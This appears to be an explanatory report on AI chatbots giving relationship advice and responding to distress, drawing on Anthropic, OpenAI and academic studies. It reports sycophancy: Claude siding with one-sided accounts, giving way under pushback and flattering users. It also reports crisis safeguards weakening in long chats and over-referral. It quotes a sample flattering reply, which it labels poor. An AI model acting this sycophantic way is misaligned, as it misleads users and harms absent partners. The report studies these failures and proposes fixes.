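In the April 2026 study that classed about 6% of conversations as personal guidance, Anthropic estimated how often Claude flatters people who come to it unprompted. Experiments cannot show this rate for a deployed assistant. Anthropic sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal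 finance 11%.

A second classifier, also a Claude model, was used to check for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, a much smaller category.

Relationship advice made up 12% of the 37,657 conversations, or about 4,520, and a quarter of those, about 1,130, were sycophantic. Across all domains, 9% of conversations were sycophantic, or about 3,390. Relationship advice therefore accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations but only an eighth of the total. In the other domains combined, the rate of sycophancy was just under 7%.

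In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. Both errors could affect people outside the chat, such as a boyfriend whose partner has already decided he is at fault, or a colleague who was only being polite.

Anthropic looked for causes and concentrated on pushback from users. People challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. (These two rates cannot average out to 9% overall, so at least one of the three figures must come from a different count.)

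More frequent pushback by itself explains very little of the gap of about 18 percentage points in sycophancy between relationship conversations and all others. Users push back in an extra 6% of conversations, and a 9-point higher risk in each of those raises the overall rate by only about half a point. Pushback may have a much stronger effect when the subject is a partner. The one-sided story may also lead the model to agree in its first reply, before the user has objected to anything. Training a model only to withstand objections would not address that early agreement.

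Anthropic's training covered some of both. The company collected ways that users push back, including criticising Claude's first assessment and supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built invented relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.

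Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Its rate also fell in other domains, and Claude Mythos Preview improved too.

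Much else changed between the two versions of Opus, and Anthropic did not train a copy without the new scenarios, so it makes no claim about how much they contributed. The test used only conversations in which earlier models had failed, so the halved rate does not mean that the 25% in everyday use fell to 12.5%. This selection may also favour newer models slightly, because some of the earlier failures were due to chance and any model would avoid some of them on a fresh attempt. The improvement is still encouraging because it appeared under pressure and extended to subjects that the training scenarios did not cover.

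### Whether people act on the advice

Flattery from a chatbot matters more if people act on its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether they do, using 2,302 adults from a representative UK sample. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

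By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among those who had talked about relationships, the figure was 70.5%. In the control group it was 59.5%, because GPT-4o also gives advice about hobbies. The trial relied on self-reports, and the control figure is a reason to treat them cautiously. Some people will report following almost any suggestion, perhaps because they think the researchers hope to hear it.

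People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Products with long-term memory store far more detail about users than the trial supplied, so they may influence people more.

Following the advice did not improve people's wellbeing more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the 20-minute conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than in the control group, and two to three weeks later the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so a general readiness to make changes could explain the difference.

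The trial had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so it cannot show that the advice was worthless. It also used an extra filter that caught harmful replies before participants saw them. After reviewing the flagged replies, the researchers judged 0.09% of all the model's replies to be potentially harmful. But their grader checked each reply as it came, and a reply that passes that check can still encourage someone to leave a decent partner. The most important finding for providers is how many people act on the advice, because it means providers cannot count on users to discount careless advice.

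### How AI advice compares with advice from people

AI advice does well when people judge it without knowing its source. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with two human replies, including the top-voted comment, to each of 50 requests from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The 161 raters, who worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources and counselling, ranked both models above the Reddit replies. The models' lead grew when the researchers asked about long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality, though GPT-5's advice seemed slightly less sycophantic.

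Length may account for part of this. In 25 of the threads, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments 113, and a longer reply can look more thorough. The raters also judged how the advice read, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for it. For relationship advice, though, the subject of the threads matters more. A warm, well-organised answer that accepts the user's account may be excellent advice for someone who can't get out of bed in the morning, but poor advice about a relationship, where it could be unfair to the absent partner.

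Good advice from a chatbot may also change how people feel about asking anyone else. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship topics with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a profile drawn from a questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for the third. Afterwards, people felt more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The memory group and the group without personal information had become less comfortable asking people for advice, but the questionnaire group had not.

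Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so makes a less natural substitute for a friend. This is a guess, and the study had no group without a chatbot. During the pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they rewrote the instructions for all three groups before the main study. A developer could check for such escalation by seeing whether the model describes a quarrel more angrily than the user did.

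### Refusing the verdict without refusing an opinion

In August 2025, OpenAI announced a change in how ChatGPT would handle high-stakes personal decisions. The company said that when a user asks a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer.

The policy fits the evidence, because a model that has heard only one side of the story doesn't have enough information to judge the relationship, and the UK trial suggests that many users would act on its judgment. The decision also belongs to the user, who will live with the result. But a provider can apply the policy so literally that its model makes the opposite error of false balance, treating both sides as equally reasonable whatever the user has described. If a man writes that his wife has emptied their joint account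 for the third time, a list of reasons to stay and reasons to go doesn't help him. It may also mislead him, since people often read a neutral reply as approval.

An assistant can give an opinion about particular behaviour and still leave the decision to the user. If a man says his wife has emptied their shared account three times without asking him, the assistant can tell him that this is a serious breach of trust, if it happened as he describes, and that the repetition makes an oversight unlikely. It can say this without knowing whether he should divorce her.

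Training against sycophancy can lead to false balance or make a model too ready to blame the user. A model that blamed every user would score perfectly on the 2,000 Reddit posts, because the crowd had blamed all the writers. Developers also need to test on quarrels in which the user was right. They can also write up the same quarrel from each partner's side and submit the two versions in separate conversations. If the model clears both partners, it is siding with whoever is typing. If it blames both or declines to comment on either, the developer has overcorrected.

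### Rewriting a reply to "Should I leave him?"

Suppose a user writes that her boyfriend of four years has forgotten her birthday for the second time. When she got upset, he told her she was being dramatic and went to the pub. She asks, "Should I leave him?" A poor reply might read:

> I'm so sorry, you deserve so much better. Calling you dramatic is classic gaslighting, and a man who forgets your birthday twice has shown you who he is. It sounds like you already know the answer. Trust your gut and leave. I'm always here for you.

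A better one might read:

> Two forgotten birthdays would hurt, and so would being called dramatic. I only know about one evening, from one of you, so I can't tell you whether to leave. I do think it was unkind of him to walk out while you were upset, and that seems more serious than forgetting the date. Is that what usually happens when you tell him he's hurt you? Are you ever afraid of how he'll react? If you're not, and this was unlike him, it could be worth telling him, when you're both calm, that walking out was worse than forgetting. It might help to think first about how he would describe that evening. I can help you work out what to say.

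Both replies open with sympathy, but "You deserve so much better" also contains a judgement of the boyfriend. The second reply sympathises with what she described, so she gets the warmth without having to accept a conclusion about him.

The better reply drops the word "gaslighting", which refers to a sustained attempt to make someone doubt their own memory or sanity. One rude remark can't establish that. Anthropic gives "definitely gaslighting" as an example of a verdict that a model should not reach from a one-sided account. The reply still takes a position on something she reported him doing, but it separates his walking out from his forgetting, since many affectionate people are bad at remembering dates.

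"It sounds like you already know the answer" implies that she has made a decision when she hasn't. In the replacement, the assistant admits what it doesn't know, explains why, and moves on. Repeating that disclaimer in every paragraph would make the reply evasive.

The two questions are included because the answers would change the advice. If he walks out whenever she is hurt, her problem is more serious than the birthday. If she is afraid of him, the second paragraph is wrong for her, so it starts with a condition. Asking her to imagine his account supplies what Cheng and colleagues found missing from sycophantic replies. This comes after the question about fear because a frightened person should not have to start by considering the other person's feelings.

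The better reply ends by offering help with one task. "I'm always here for you" would encourage emotional reliance and promise a loyalty that a chatbot can't provide. The reply also doesn't tell her to talk to a friend, whom she may be trying not to burden. Asking her later who else knows them both would probably work better than an instruction.

Her next message may well be "So you're taking his side." Claude's sycophancy rate doubled when users pushed back like this, so a developer should test the second reply as carefully as the first. If she adds that he has walked out every month for a year, that is new information, and the assistant should change its assessment and say why. If she only repeats that he is selfish, it can acknowledge her anger and keep its assessment. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer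 after the user objected. Opus 4.7 instead explained that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

### When the account suggests abuse

Now suppose the same user answers the second question by saying that she is sometimes afraid, and that her boyfriend checks her phone and doesn't like her seeing her sister. The assistant still has only her side, but the balance of risks has changed. Advice to consider his point of view could keep her in danger if her account is true, while information about a domestic-abuse service would do him little harm even if she has exaggerated. The assistant can therefore respond to the risk without first deciding whether her account is true.

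Some signs of abuse are obvious, such as hitting, threats, forced sex or damage to her belongings. Others form a pattern of control that may involve no violence. He may track her location, control the money, cut her off from friends and family, or threaten to hurt himself if she leaves. Often the most informative signs are that she fears him and plans her day around his temper. Choking, threats to kill and worsening violence point to particularly high danger, even if she mentions them only in passing.

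Sycophancy can also lead an assistant to excuse a partner's abuse. Many people who live with abuse play it down, blame themselves or want to hear that the relationship is basically fine. A user may write that her partner only pushed her once and that she had provoked him. An assistant that tends to adopt the user's view will accept this account, and may help her plan how to provoke him less. It should tell her plainly that pushing her was not acceptable and that she did not cause it. It can base this on the act she described, without diagnosing him as a narcissist, which it has no means of doing and which she may feel obliged to argue against.

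Several pieces of ordinarily sensible advice become risky:

| Advice for an ordinary quarrel | Problem if he is abusive | Safer approach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him calmly how you feel | He may punish her for raising it | Ask whether she is safe now and what usually happens when she objects |
| Think about how he sees it | She may already spend her days doing so | Ask what she needs and what she is afraid of |
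| Try couples counselling | She may be unable to speak freely in front of him, or may pay for it afterwards | Suggest a specialist service that she can speak to alone |
| Leave, if you're so unhappy | Violence often escalates when a partner leaves | Help her reach someone who can plan a safe departure with her |

An eager, supportive model is most likely to get the last row wrong. Telling a woman to "leave him tonight" can be dangerous if her abuser is at home and she has nowhere to go, even though it sounds like the opposite of sycophancy towards him. Unless the danger is immediate, she is usually the best judge of when to leave, because she knows what sets him off. If it is immediate, the assistant should refer her to crisis services before discussing the relationship.

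The conversation can also put her at risk. A man who checks her phone may read the chat, so the assistant should mention this early and suggest that she use a device he can't access. Saved memories, next-day check-ins and notifications that show the topic should be off for such a conversation, and no agent should have permission to email or message him. Deleting everything is not always safe, because a suddenly empty history may make him suspicious, and she may later want a record of what he did.

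An account of abuse can come from the person doing the harm. A man might write that his girlfriend is cruel and secretive, that she left without a word, and that he needs to find out where she is staying. He may be sincere, and some of what he says may be true. The assistant can respond to his distress and give him the number of a support service, as it would for her. Even if his story is sympathetic, it should not help him find her, get into her accounts or write a message that pressures her to come back.

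## Recognising distress and responding to it

The woman who is afraid of her boyfriend may write, a few messages later, that she can't see the point of going on. Responding to that is more urgent than giving relationship advice. The assistant has to notice the remark, connect it with what she has already written, choose a reply and point her towards help. Sometimes the provider also has to bring in another person. Each step depends on the one before, so a carefully worded reply won't help her if the system has taken her remark for a figure of speech. Most of the evidence in this section concerns ChatGPT, because OpenAI has described how it handles every step.

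### Noticing risk in a single message

OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond supportively when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves. Separate programs called classifiers then check ChatGPT's replies and block those that break the rules. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that brings up a banner with crisis resources, and Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide or self-harm.

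OpenAI admitted in the same post, from August 2025, that some content had got past its classifiers, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. Users can also be in danger without sounding despairing. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A model could treat this as playful and ask an interested question, which might encourage them. Dark language may also come from someone who is not in danger, such as a worker complaining that "this deadline is killing me" or a novelist writing a character in despair.

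False alarms are easier to find than misses because a user who gets a hotline number after joking about a deadline may well complain. In the logs, a miss looks like an ordinary reply to an ordinary message, so nobody has a reason to review it. Stamatis and Hull (2026) looked for misses in more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support. Failures were far rarer than on published test sets, which concentrate on hard cases. The safeguards had missed 0.38% of the sessions flagged for possible risk. That rate excludes unflagged sessions, and the audit came from Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot.

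Recognising a crisis is also a different skill from acting on it, so testing only the first does not show whether a model can do the second. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately. To test recognition, it had models sort messages into six kinds of crisis, using a scheme from earlier work led by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, and rate suicide risk on a five-level clinical scale. To test responses, it used a language model to grade how appropriately the models moved from ordinary support to urgent help. The twelve models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none did well in all eight of the benchmark's areas, which also cover matters such as privacy and fairness.

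### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column of the table applies those percentages to the more than 800 million weekly users reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
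|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition than the user figure, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

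An example with invented error rates shows how hard it is to detect something this rare. Of one million weekly users, 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk. The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm for 90% of the people at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm for 99% of everyone else.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
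| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, about 12%, concern someone at risk. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of the people who are safe, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber true ones by more than seven to one. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.86% for half the alarms to be correct. A reviewer would have to check about 6,600 users without an alarm to find one of the 150 at-risk users the detector missed, so it makes more sense to sample conversations that fell just short of the threshold.

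The same problem affects estimates of prevalence. This detector would flag 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its figures significantly, and it gives no error rates for the systems that produced them.

How much a provider can automate depends on what happens when an alarm is raised. If ChatGPT only replies more carefully or asks how the person is, seven unnecessary questions for each necessary one are acceptable. Many of the false alarms will involve people who are miserable but not suicidal, and some of them may welcome the question. If every alarm sent the police, about seven in eight visits would be to people who were not at risk, and some of those visits would do harm.

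People could review the alarms, but with 800 million users this detector would raise about nine million a week. At five minutes per alarm, that would take nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. A second automatic check could first reduce the number of alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, 92% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the two checks together would miss 285 people per million users instead of 150. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the two detectors would often misclassify the same wording.

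### Following risk through a long conversation

A detector that scores each message separately would probably miss signs of distress that only emerge from several messages together. For example, a man who asks for help finding his dog a new home may be moving to a smaller flat, but if he wrote an hour earlier that everyone would be better off without him, he may be preparing for suicide.

A model's behaviour can also get worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI explained this only by saying that parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

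The way chatbots produce text may help explain why their responses to distress can get worse in long conversations. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, so as the conversation grows, its text, including the model's own earlier replies, can outweigh the effect of training. If those replies have gradually accepted the user's hopelessness, the next one is likely to do the same. Sycophancy probably speeds this up, since each reply concedes a little more. In a very long chat, the earliest messages, possibly including the first warning, may also no longer fit into the text that the model can process.

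Because the decline is gradual, a tester who reads only the opening replies will pass a model that later fails. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios in which models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in these conversations.

When a user starts a new chat, the chatbot can lose access to warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company addresses this with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about what the user disclosed. A specially trained model writes them in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI designed them to be separate from the memory that personalises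 ordinary replies, so a disclosure of suicidal thoughts should not affect a later request for a recipe.

OpenAI tested the summaries on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. Safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Within one long conversation, the company's wider update produced 50% more safe responses when the risk was suicide or self-harm, and 16% more when the danger was to someone else. OpenAI published no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In the second case, the model would still fail to respond safely 70% of the time.

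In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary records a novelist's plot as her own plan, ChatGPT may treat her warily for as long as the summary lasts, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for her to read or correct it. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most people, but an average would not reveal harm to the few whose summaries are wrong.

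OpenAI has since run harder tests of the same ability, using conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, reports significant gains on all of these tests. It also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests, which matters because a model can easily score well on safety by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones.

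### Choosing the reply

Someone must decide in advance how the system should reply when it recognises distress. For its October 2025 programme, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the kinds of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired behaviour in each. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies or rating their safety. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to follow the guides and measured the change in three ways.

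| Area | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | Compliance on hard test conversations, before and after | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The live figures and the test scores compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version. The clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o, so their smaller percentages do not contradict those results.

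OpenAI's headline claim of a 65 to 80% reduction comes from the live traffic. It estimated how often replies failed to comply fully with its guides before and after the update, and published the relative fall but not the rates themselves. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies in August to 3.5% after the update, or from 1% to 0.35%. The estimate can include only conversations that OpenAI identified as sensitive, and the published figure does not separate clumsy replies from dangerous ones. It also doesn't measure whether more users called a hotline or fewer came to harm, because it covers only what ChatGPT wrote.

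The test scores exaggerate how bad the August model was in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also reports that the share of replies that followed the rules rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89% in those about self-harm instructions.

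The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, though this is better than the 50% expected from random answers. A compliance score of 97% means that the model nearly always follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply, which some of these clinicians might have written differently.

OpenAI's sample replies illustrate what the guides ask for. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model takes his fear seriously without confirming the delusion, telling him plainly that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then offers grounding exercises and suggests people he could talk to. But the reply is very long for someone in a panic, and the crisis line appears near the end.

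In OpenAI's example of emotional reliance, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people offer, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Platformer objected that the question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. Asking who else in the user's life is easy to talk to would work better.

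### Whether the improvements lasted

The gains on emotional reliance shrank slightly within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reported small declines for both new models on the hard tests. Early measurements in live traffic also suggested a decline for Instant, with low statistical confidence, but showed an improvement for Thinking.

OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports results from tests in which a simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies, so the conversation can go wrong in different ways. The scores are the share of the model's replies that complied with policy.

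| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The failure rate on self-harm rose from 3.3% with the June update to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model, noting that undesired replies had not increased in its live experiments. Those experiments are weak reassurance because undesired replies are so rare in live traffic that measurements from such small trials have wide error bars, as OpenAI had explained in November 2025.

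Scoring each reply separately can also make a conversation seem safer than it is. If failures occurred at random, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 49% chance of containing at least one at the June model's rate, and an 88% chance at GPT-5.6 Sol's. Real failures probably cluster in fewer conversations, and OpenAI made the simulated users deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary chats. Developers should still report how many conversations contained any failure, because one bad reply may be enough to harm a user in danger.

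GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas in September. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors, with no statistically significant differences. The quality of a crisis reply can therefore depend on which model a user's plan provides. OpenAI has partly addressed this by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and other providers with several models would be wise to do the same.

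### Referring the user to help

When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT suggests professional help and refers them to a crisis service based on their country. In August 2025, it referred users to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. The simplest failure is a wrong or closed number, which a provider can find by testing every listing regularly.

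Even a correct hotline number doesn't help if the user ignores it. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that pressing a button might be easier than switching to the phone app. A provider can count how often it displays a hotline, but that does not show how often anyone calls. A user who ignores the number may change the subject, write "never mind", or reword the same message until the hotline notice stops appearing. A provider that treats an end to alarming messages as success would record all three as improvements.

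Most of the distressed users whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already in treatment, but the usual advice to see a professional is meant for people who aren't. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. She had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend about them. For someone in that position, "Does your therapist know it has got this bad?" is a better question than "Have you considered therapy?", and the assistant can help them write the first sentence of what to tell the therapist.

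Other users have no professional to tell, sometimes because they can't afford one. If the assistant keeps telling them to see a therapist, they will conclude that it has nothing else to offer. It should ask what they have tried and what they can afford, then suggest something specific, such as a free line they can text, a clinic that charges according to income, or an appointment with a family doctor. It can also help them prepare for any of these. If there is nothing nearby, it should say so and keep helping them get through the next few hours.

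### Bringing in another person

ChatGPT can also alert someone the user knows. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature for adults, extending the alerts that parents of teenagers could already receive. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. The message explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcript.

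To limit false alarms, OpenAI requires people to opt in, which reduces the number of cases, and has a person review every alert before it goes out. It aims to finish the review within an hour. That is quick for a team reading private conversations but may be too slow for someone in immediate danger, so the assistant still has to direct that person to emergency services.

The feature depends on choices that people in distress may find hard to make. People who talk to a chatbot to avoid burdening others have a reason not to nominate a friend. A user may also nominate a partner who later becomes abusive, and although users can remove a contact at any time, the partner may be watching the settings. Warning users that their contact may be alerted is fair to them, but it may also teach them to stop mentioning suicide. Counting alerts would not reveal this, but OpenAI could check for it by comparing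 what users disclose before and after their first warning.

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently. Human reviewers can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. In August 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing the private nature of conversations with ChatGPT. That choice is defensible, given how many automatic alarms are likely to be false. Under this policy, though, OpenAI will not send help to an adult who has named no contact and ignores the hotline, even if its system has clearly detected the danger.

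### Refusing, referring or staying in the conversation

An assistant has to refuse some requests, especially for information that would help someone hurt themselves, but it can still continue the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to give whatever part of an answer is safe, an approach it calls safe completions, though the part that helps a suicidal user is rarely information. A user who gets only a refusal and a phone number may conclude that even the chatbot wants to be rid of them.

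Referring a user to a hotline can do harm when there is no crisis. A man who writes that he has cried every day since his father's funeral is grieving. If the chatbot responds with a hotline number, he may conclude that his grief is abnormal or that he has said too much, and next time he may leave out the worst part. Asking him a question first does much less harm, and his answer often shows whether he needs the number. Automatic referral protects the provider more reliably than it helps the user, so a company that fears blame will tend to set the threshold for referral too low.

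A chatbot that stays in the conversation can still direct the person to help. But safeguards have tended to weaken in longer conversations, and the person may confide in the chatbot instead of telling anyone else. OpenAI's tests grade replies and do not follow users afterwards, so they cannot show whether staying or ending the conversation leaves people safer. The best default is probably to stay while working towards a handover to a person, and to judge the conversation by whether it brings that handover closer.

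As an example, an adult writes that he can't afford therapy, that the hotline he tried just read from a script, and that he doesn't want to be here any more. The assistant could reply:

> I'm sorry the hotline let you down when you'd made the effort to call. When you say you don't want to be here any more, do you mean you're thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on that soon, please call emergency services now, or get to someone who can stay with you. If it's not that close, can you tell me what went wrong on the call? A free text line might suit you better. Is there anyone who'd want to know that tonight is this bad? You wouldn't have to explain it all. You could just ask, "Can you stay on the phone with me for a bit?"

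The reply asks directly about suicide because "I don't want to be here" can also mean that he hates his flat or his job. Crisis workers ask about suicide in plain words because people tend to answer vague questions vaguely. The reply includes emergency advice before he has answered, in case he doesn't write again. It treats his complaint about the hotline as information about what kind of help might work, and gives him a sentence he can send to a friend without having to describe his whole state of mind first.

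If he says he is in danger now, the assistant should drop the other questions and keep its messages short until he has reached someone. If he says he is only exhausted, it can provisionally believe him and talk about the exhaustion, but it should ask again if he later mentions saying goodbye to people or giving his things away.

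## What is different when the user is under 18

The man who doesn't want to be here any more can ring a friend, look for another therapist or move out of a flat he hates. A fifteen-year-old who writes the same words has fewer options. His friends are fifteen too, he probably needs a parent to arrange and pay for treatment, and he can't move out if the trouble is at home. Nearly all the experiments described so far recruited only adults, so designers have to rely mainly on surveys, general research about adolescence, and the allegations in a growing number of lawsuits when they plan for younger users.

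### How many young people do this

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. According to RAND, where several of the researchers work, about as many young people (19.8%) reported receiving professional counselling.

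Among those who had asked a chatbot for advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody about it. These percentages are less precise than the first because they come from only about 190 people. The margin of error on the 63.3% is at least seven points either way.

The sample also includes adults, who use chatbots this way more often, so the share among minors must be below 19.2%. The odds of use were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. For example, if 9% of the youngest group had used chatbots this way, about 27% of the oldest group would have.

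McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports a much higher figure in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, and 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

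The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) found that teenagers in Brazil were more than twice as likely as those in France to use chatbots frequently to express thoughts and feelings. The highest figure comes from *Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support* (Myers, Kouros and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed pupils on eight school campuses.

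| Survey | Ages | Use that it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% of all teenagers |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% of everyone surveyed |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems, ever | 37% of AI users |
| Bickham and colleagues | 13–17 | Expressing thoughts and feelings, often or almost always | 34% (Brazil), 31% (US) and 14% (France) of chatbot users |
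| Myers and colleagues | 11–18 | Social and emotional support | 49.5% |

Some of the gap arises because Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers surveyed, while Common Sense Media's 37% is a share of children who used some form of AI. Since 64% of the teenagers in the Pew survey used chatbots, its 12% equals about 19% of chatbot users. In the Common Sense Media survey, 86% of children used some form of AI, so its 37% equals about 32% of all children surveyed.

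Differences in the surveys' wording explain much of the remaining gap. Suppose a girl asks ChatGPT how to answer a friend who left her out of a party. Common Sense Media would count her because she discussed a personal problem. McBain and colleagues would count her if she was sad or angry when she asked. Pew's 12% would include her only if she considered the answer emotional support or advice, and many teenagers would just say they had asked a question. Pew also recruited its teenagers through their parents, which may have made some of them less willing to admit to getting such support or advice from a chatbot.

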